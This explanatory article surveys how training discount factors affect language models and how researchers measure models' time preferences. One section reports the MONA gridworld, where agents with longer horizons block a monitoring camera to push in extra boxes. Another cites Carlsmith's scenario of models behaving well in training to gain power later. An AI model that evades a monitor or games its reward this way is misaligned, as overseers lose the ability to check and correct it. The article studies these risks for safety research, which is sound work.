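Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, lowered γ in a different way and got much worse results. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned from another model's examples to write long chains of reasoning. They then trained it with a reward that depended on correctness and length, and a penalty for repetition, each with its own discount factor. The table shows the results when they changed only the reward's discount factor and kept the penalty's at 0.99.

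| Discount factor for correctness | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | TheoremQA (%) | MMLU-Pro sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the model did worse on all four tests than before this training. It also abandoned lines of thought sooner, which Yeo and colleagues measured by counting how often it wrote "alternatively". In one example, it had to solve p(p(x)) = x for a quadratic function p. It considered fixed points, then whether p was invertible, then the roots of p(p(x)) − x, and dismissed the last idea as complicated without trying it.

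Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model undervalued useful intermediate steps. Their algorithm credits each token with a share of the final reward that shrinks with the token's distance from the end of the response. At γ = 0.99, a token 500 steps before the end gets 0.7 per cent of that reward, so the model learns almost nothing about whether an early idea eventually helped. They compare this with research on delayed gratification in animals' brains.

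Ayoub and colleagues' method gives every token in a response the same discounted reward, because it maximises the discounted return from the start of the response and all the tokens contribute to that return. Discounting from each token onwards also changes which parts of the response the model learns from, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed entirely to a more impatient objective. Responses in Yeo and colleagues' training could also be much longer, up to about 14,000 tokens, so the same γ had a stronger effect.

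With the discount factor for correctness at 1, lowering the factor for the repetition penalty from 1 to 0.999 raised accuracy on three of the four tests. The penalty should discourage the phrase the model has just repeated, not everything it wrote beforehand. Pitis showed that combining rewards with different discount factors can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. Yeo and colleagues used different factors to give the model clearer feedback and did not test the effect on planning.

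Fatemi and colleagues describe another way in which γ can interfere with learning. Many algorithms predict the final reward after every token and learn from changes in the prediction. If the prediction stays at V, the error is 0 when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the prediction should grow as the reward gets closer, so an unchanged prediction produces an error of −(1−γ)V at every token. Fatemi and colleagues warn that this may make training worse and recommend adjusting λ, which controls how much weight the algorithm gives to later prediction errors, instead of γ.

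They also show that response length can change while γ and the reward stay fixed, so a change in length does not by itself show that a model's discount factor was changed. They prove that with γ = 1 and λ below 1, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, tends to favour shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. They then trained a small model on four problems that it always failed, with a reward of −0.5 each time. As training reduced the algorithm's measure of error, the responses grew longer, although the extra reasoning did not raise the reward.

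### Longer horizons and a flawed reward

Looking further ahead can make an agent's behaviour worse if its reward is flawed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training advanced AI systems to choose, in each state s, the action a with the highest immediate reward r(s, a). This is the same as setting γ to 0 or the planning horizon to one step. To let the system carry out longer tasks, an overseer adds an approval reward for actions that seem useful for the future. The overseer must judge each action without seeing its results.

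Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in a small simulated world, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box entering the hole. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can first block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

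This resembles the waiting choice between 1 unit soon and 2 units later, except that the designers regard getting the 2 units as cheating. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the penalty for extra steps is at most 0.5, less than the second box is worth. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated policies for horizons from one step to the full length of a run, with the same rewards at every horizon. For a horizon of M steps, their program set every state's value to 0, updated the values M times, and then chose the best action according to those values. With accurate approval from the overseer, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. The number of starting positions from which the agent blocked the camera increased as the horizon grew.

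When the overseer's approval was less accurate, agents often failed to push in any box unless they had a longer horizon. Even with a lot of random error in the approval, however, some intermediate horizons produced good results without cheating. With no approval at all, agents also needed a longer horizon to complete the task. When cheating was harder because blocking the camera took more boxes, it began only at longer horizons.

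Farquhar and colleagues could also have corrected the reward. They define an ideal reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box, and an agent that maximises it over the full run pushes in one box. With good approval, a short horizon produced the same behaviour even though the reward was still flawed. Changing the horizon changed the sum that the agent maximised but not the designers' intended objective.

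A longer horizon does not always produce more reward or more cheating. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the option that looks better over two steps turns out badly afterwards. An agent can also begin a scheme that extends beyond its horizon if the first part looks worthwhile, and may then discover the rest once it falls within the horizon.

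### Why the training discount need not become the agent's time preference

In the grid experiment, the program calculated the policy directly from the horizon, so the training horizon was also the agent's horizon. The link is less direct for a neural network, because the discount factor affects which behaviours training reinforces, but the finished network need not contain it.

The time steps discounted in training may also differ from the delays in an agent's later choices. Suppose a language model trained with γ = 0.999 per token is asked whether someone should take 1 unit now or 2 units in three days. Either answer takes about the same number of tokens, so the discount applies almost equally to both. The model therefore learns whichever answer the training reward favors, almost regardless of the discount. A preference for short responses does not imply a preference for early payments.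 Training at γ = 1 also does not necessarily produce a model that weighs all dates equally. The models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) showed some impatience about money, although undiscounted training is standard.

An agent may even learn to care about a longer period than its training covered. Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. That goal could lead to good results within the ten minutes, so training would not necessarily remove it. Even if the goal somewhat reduced the model's reward, it might persist because training does not eliminate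 every imperfect policy.

One-step training can also produce far-sighted behavior if the rewards measure long-term results. In the waiting choice, suppose the reward for the agent's first action is everything it collects over the next three steps. Waiting then has an immediate reward of 2 and taking the 1 unit has a reward of 1, so an agent with γ = 0 waits.

Repeated retraining can extend this effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes recommendation systems that learn to pick the item with the best predicted long-term result. Operators deploy the system, measure results under its new policy and train it again. If the predictions are accurate enough, each round improves on the last policy, and the policies approach the one that full long-term reinforcement learning would find. The paper notes that prediction errors and changing conditions may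 prevent this in practice, and that researchers have not yet studied to what extent.

Jan Leike and colleagues argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that an agent trained only on immediate rewards has no incentive to make sacrifices now for a later benefit. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for their one-step method. When the agent chooses an action, its objective gives it a reason to influence the present state and reward, but not later ones. Training with this method can also undo a long-term strategy. When Farquhar and colleagues used it to further train a network that always blocked the camera, the network learned to push in a single box. However, the method also adds approval, so the shorter horizon may not fully explain this change.

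These arguments concern what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues state that removing an incentive does not guarantee a short-sighted policy. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has learned from a large amount of human writing, and developers may have trained it to show a particular character. Either could give it long-term aims that later one-step training neither rewards nor removes. Yeo and colleagues showed that γ can affect how persistently a model reasons, but they measured its behaviour over tokens, the same steps they discounted.

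*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training a model with several discount factors, each paired with its own instruction, such as "Work as quickly as possible" for strong discounting. If this worked, the same network would be hasty or thorough depending on the instruction, with no further training. It would then be even harder to assign the model a single discount factor.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) changed the time preference of the language model Qwen3-32B without retraining it. They recorded the model's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers and calculated the average difference. Adding a large multiple of this difference to its activity while it answered new questions about money raised how often it chose the later payment from 55 to 80 per cent, and subtracting it lowered this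 to 36 per cent. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

Neither the model's training nor its discount factor changed, so a shift in time preference is not evidence that someone altered γ. Mráz and Shenk caution that the difference may also reflect other qualities of long-term answers, such as being more abstract. A moderate push in the long-term direction also improved the model's travel plans, which suggests the push affected more than preferences.

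No published study appears to test whether the discount factor used in training carries over to a language model's choices between earlier and later rewards. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions and rewards, with γ = 1 for one and a lower value for the other. They could then compare the copies' response lengths and ask both to choose between money now and more money later, as *EconEvals* (2025) does with existing models. If only the response lengths differed, the lower γ would have affected how the model uses tokens but not how it weighs money now against money later.

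## Measuring time preference in language models and comparing versions

Researchers estimate a language model's discount factor from its choices, because nobody can look it up in the trained model. They offer the model many choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, and find how large the later sum must be before the model chooses it. Repeating this for several delays gives a discount curve, and they then check how well one curve accounts for all the answers. To compare two versions of a model, they ask both the same questions.

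A single question rarely separates two versions of a model. If each step is one year, the waiting choice is between 100 dollars now and 200 dollars in three years, and a chooser should wait if its yearly interest rate is below 23 per cent. The models in the comparison described next had overall rates between 4 and 11 per cent, so at those rates all of them would wait.

### An interest rate inferred from choices

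In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between 100 dollars immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The later sum varied in small steps across a range, which at one month ran from 100.10 to 105 dollars. Each model answered every question 20 times and explained its choices. The two options swapped places in half of the repetitions, in case their order affected the choice.

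Someone with a constant interest rate would take the 100 dollars unless the later sum exceeded a certain amount. For each model, Fish and colleagues estimated the yearly rate that best predicted its actual choices. They also calculated a reliability score, which is 1 minus the average gap between predicted and actual choices. A model that follows one rate perfectly scores 1, and a model that answers at random scores about 0.5.

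A model that always waited, however small the extra sum, would also score 1 for reliability, with an implied rate of 0. A high score therefore does not show that a model takes the delay into account. To test that, Fish and colleagues ran a second test whose prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted the model to apply. The 15 models tested chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time.

The table shows the implied yearly rates, in per cent, for three pairs of older and newer models.

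| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.87 |
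| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.98 |

The newer Claude and GPT models discounted delayed money less than the older ones, and the newer Gemini model discounted it more. The smallest payment in one year that a model chose over 100 dollars now fell from about 110 dollars for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 106 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It rose from about 105 dollars for Gemini 2.5 Pro to nearly 113 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

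The overall rate can stay almost the same between versions while the rate at a particular delay changes. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came between the two Claude models in the table, had an overall rate of 6.9 per cent, close to Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 6.8, but its rate at one month was 12.1 per cent, nearly twice its successor's. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is also at one month.

Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.75, and it tended to be higher for newer models. A low score can mean that a model answers erratically or that it applies different discount rates to different delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay taken separately but only 0.84 overall, because no single rate fits both its discount rate of 24.8 per cent at one month and its rate of 9.0 per cent at five years.

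Fish and colleagues checked whether small changes in wording mattered by giving the user one of 36 names and repeating the test on six models at a single delay. Differences between models explained 97.9 per cent of the variance in implied rates, and the names had no significant effect. The share explained by model differences was so high partly because the six included Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose rate was at least twice that of any of the others. Changing a name is also a very small change, so the test does not show that the rates would stay the same with a different task or different sums.

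The *EconEvals* results cover models released up to November 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on newer ones. The closest recent work concerns risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, with predecessors from the same families on identical tests. A study of time preference could use the same design.

### Different questionnaires, different curves

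Researchers have given GPT-4o several of these questionnaires, with conflicting results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for a model to value the two equally, and plotted the reciprocal as a discount curve. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, but an exponential one fitted them poorly. Among the models they analysed, hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better.

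Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve from their main analysis, so the trend describes only the models with consistent curves. They also conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape alone does not imply this, because if the impatience parameter k is 1 per month, a payment a year away has only 1/13 of its full weight.

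GPT-4o's implied rate in *EconEvals* also falls as the delay grows, as it would under hyperbolic discounting, but more abruptly. The table compares the rate with two simple models, using continuously compounded interest. The first is a hyperbolic curve that matches GPT-4o's rate at one month. The second is a constant interest rate of 5.5 per cent plus a flat charge of 60 cents for any delay.

| Implied yearly rate (%) | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
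|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Hyperbolic curve | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.9 |
| 5.5 per cent plus 60 cents | 12.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

The flat charge fits much better. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 10 per cent interest plus a flat charge of 1.25 dollars gives rates of 24.8, 12.4, 11.1 and 10.2 per cent at the four delays, close to the actual 24.8, 12.4, 12.0 and 9.0. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that models may expect a cost from switching to the later payment. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose 100 dollars now over 105 dollars in a month, writing that the extra 5 dollars would not make up for the wait and the effort of keeping track of the payment.

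A charge for the inconvenience of waiting is part of the rewards, not the discounting. Much of the jump from 6.8 to 24.8 per cent between the two Gemini models at one month could therefore come from a difference of about a dollar in this charge. The charge does not explain why Gemini 3 Pro Preview still required higher interest at longer delays. It also does not explain the curve that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, because 60 cents hardly matters when the alternative is 1,000 dollars.

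*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the same November 2024 release of GPT-4o as *EconEvals* and found no clear time preference. The questions offered choices between sums of around 20 cents, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The model saw a list of eight choices and replied only with the number of the first one at which it would take the later payment. GPT-4o's answers to the same list varied widely. This may be partly because the sums were so small, or because the reply format left the model no room to work out an interest rate.

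Mazyaki and colleagues also told 12 models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini substantially changed their choices in the instructed direction, while GPT-4o's choices moved in the opposite direction. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini were also more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave identical answers on every trial, so a comparison of versions by consistency alone would rank them highest.

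### Models without an orderly curve

Some models show no recognisable trade-off between money and delay. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on choices between a sooner and a later sum of money, with delays of one week to six months. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depended on the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the sooner one. A longer delay should require a larger premium, but most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason before answering. For Qwen3-4B, the estimated premium required was smaller for longer delays.

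The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which gave larger amounts for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, though reasoning changed the size of the increase. This matters for comparing versions, because newer models often reason by default and older ones may be unable to. For example, GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, but GPT-5 reasoned before answering the *EconEvals* questions, so the fall in the implied rate from 6.7 to 4.9 per cent may come partly from the reasoning. Both Claude models in the table ran with extended reasoning switched off, so comparing them avoids this problem.

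These results are compatible with *EconEvals*, which tested larger commercial models, but they show that researchers need to check for an orderly curve before interpreting its slope. A model may not treat the question as a choice at all. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it preferred 20 or 30 dollars, it reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and decided to answer "indifferent", but then chose the 30 dollars.

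*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, reports that language models had a k below 0.005 on a standard 27-question test, between a third and an eighth of the human value of about 0.013. If delay is measured in days, as it normally is for this test, 100 dollars now is worth as much as 139 dollars in 30 days at the human value, and as much as 105 to 113 dollars at the models' values. The models were more patient than people but far less patient than the models in *EconEvals*, which required at most about 102 dollars after a month in place of 100 dollars now. The two studies used different models and different questions, and either or both could explain the gap.

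Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models took account of a deadline. A model had to choose between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the first payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year payment about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the later payment. Without a deadline, its preference had stayed the same when the options swapped places, so stability on one kind of question did not carry over to the other. Only some models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

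Qwen3-4B's preference could also be shifted without retraining. Adding a "long-term" direction to the model's internal activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Stronger adjustments made the model's writing worse. As in Mráz and Shenk's experiment on a larger Qwen model, the training had not changed, so a comparison of released versions should use the same system instructions and no hidden adjustments to either model.

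### Money, users and markets

Choices about money are weak evidence of patience when people can borrow and save. Suppose a user can do both at 5 per cent a year, and the model must choose for them between 100 dollars now and 108 dollars in a year. Even a very impatient user should take the 108, because they can borrow about 103 dollars against it to spend today. If the later sum is only 103 dollars, even a very patient user should take the 100, save it and have 105 in a year. The best choice depends on the market interest rate, not on how much the user values the future. The waiting choice avoids this problem because the agent cannot borrow or save its units.

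A model that chose well for such a user would start choosing the later payment when it reached 105 dollars, whatever the model's own time preference. GPT-5's results look much like this. Its implied rate was between 4.7 and 5.4 per cent at all four delays, and its reliability score was the highest of the 16. If the next version's implied rate were 4 per cent, its beliefs about the world might have changed because it had learned from more recent text in which interest rates were lower.

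The prompt in *EconEvals* also mentions a user without describing them, so the model has to guess what they would want. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* similarly found that a Llama model, in its reasoning, treated the decision maker's risk preference as unspecified and filled in a default, which changed with the amount at stake. Once the scenario described the decision maker and the purpose of the decision, the model was almost exactly risk-neutral in 20 of 21 cases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview may also have been guessing about the user, since it was the only model in the names test whose implied rate differed significantly between male and female names.

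The test with a stated interest rate supports this reading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a default rate of 11.4 per cent, but when the prompt gave a different rate, the model applied that rate correctly 97 per cent of the time. Defaults still matter because people often delegate decisions without stating their preferences. As Fish and colleagues point out, the model may then follow its own tendencies while users assume it is following theirs.

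### Answers and conduct

A model's questionnaire answers may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences by describing two outcomes and asking the model which it preferred. Such answers can be very consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings estimated from seven models' answers predicted 94 per cent of their other answers on average, yet the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour.

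In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour, though for attitudes to other people and the environment rather than time preference. They gave models 15 standard questionnaires and had them play three games in which private gain conflicted with the common good. Preferences estimated from the questionnaires did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but preferences estimated from one game did help to predict behaviour in the others.

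Their method is also useful for studying time preference. For each model, they estimated what it valued, how strongly it discounted later consequences, and how often it looked only one step ahead. They treat discounting and short lookahead as imperfections in decision-making rather than as values. Whether these belong to a model's goal or to its method of pursuing that goal is therefore a question for language models too, and the estimates alone cannot answer it. But estimating them separately from values at least prevents us from mistaking bad planning for indifference to the outcome.

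Few tests observe a language model actually waiting. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiments, in which children could eat one treat now or get more by waiting. It analyses how long models hold out over a series of simulated minutes. Unlike a questionnaire, such a test can catch a model that says it would wait and then gives in. But the minutes are simulated, and the model may treat the exercise as a story about self-control.

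### Evidence that a version's objective has changed

A difference in implied interest rates is a reason to investigate further, but the researcher should first check that it is larger than the differences produced by rewording the questions, changing the sums or reordering the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the order of a model's preferences over risky investments was fairly stable but their strength was not, and that this instability showed only when two options were almost equally good, as they are at a switching point. If the newer version needs 106 dollars in a year instead of 105 to give up 100 now, the difference may be noise. Noise is an unlikely explanation if the newer version turns down 150 dollars in a year for 100 now and the older version never does.

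The next step is to replace money with something that nobody can borrow, save or invest. In a game, each version could choose between 1 point now and 2 points three rounds later, with both rewards certain and no penalty for waiting. The researcher should vary the points and the delays separately, to distinguish the effect of a lower reward from that of stronger discounting. If the two versions make the same choices in the game, their different answers about money probably came from different assumptions about interest rates, risk or inconvenience.

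If the versions still differ, the researcher can state the user's preference. If the newer version takes the 1 point when the instructions don't state a preference, but waits when the user asks for the highest total, it has a different default that the user can override. If it takes the 1 point despite this request, while correctly saying that waiting gives more, that is much stronger evidence of an objective of its own. The models in *EconEvals* showed little sign of this when given an interest rate to follow.

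Researchers should also test whether the choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one depends on how far away both rewards are. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days, which researchers can compare with a choice between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow. Halevy's experiment showed that when people reverse their preference between the two choices, this does not prove that they are inconsistent. But a language model with fixed weights gives the same distribution of answers to the same prompt on any date. If nothing in the prompt reveals the date or the earlier plan, a reversal today predicts that the model will abandon its plan after 30 days.

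The last check is a long task in which early effort brings benefits much later, such as a programming project where writing tests at the start saves work at the end. If a version's objective gives less weight to the future, its behavior should reflect that in this task as well as in the game. If a version skips the tests, the researcher should give it a correct forecast of their benefit to check whether only its planning was at fault.

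Researchers could test how well these checks work by deliberately changing a model's preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that further training gave an open model preset levels of risk tolerance, which its later choices matched closely. Researchers could likewise train copies of one model to apply different interest rates, say 5 and 20 per cent, and then give both the questionnaire, the game and the long task. If the copies differed only in their questionnaire answers, a similar difference between two released versions would be weak evidence that they pursue different objectives.
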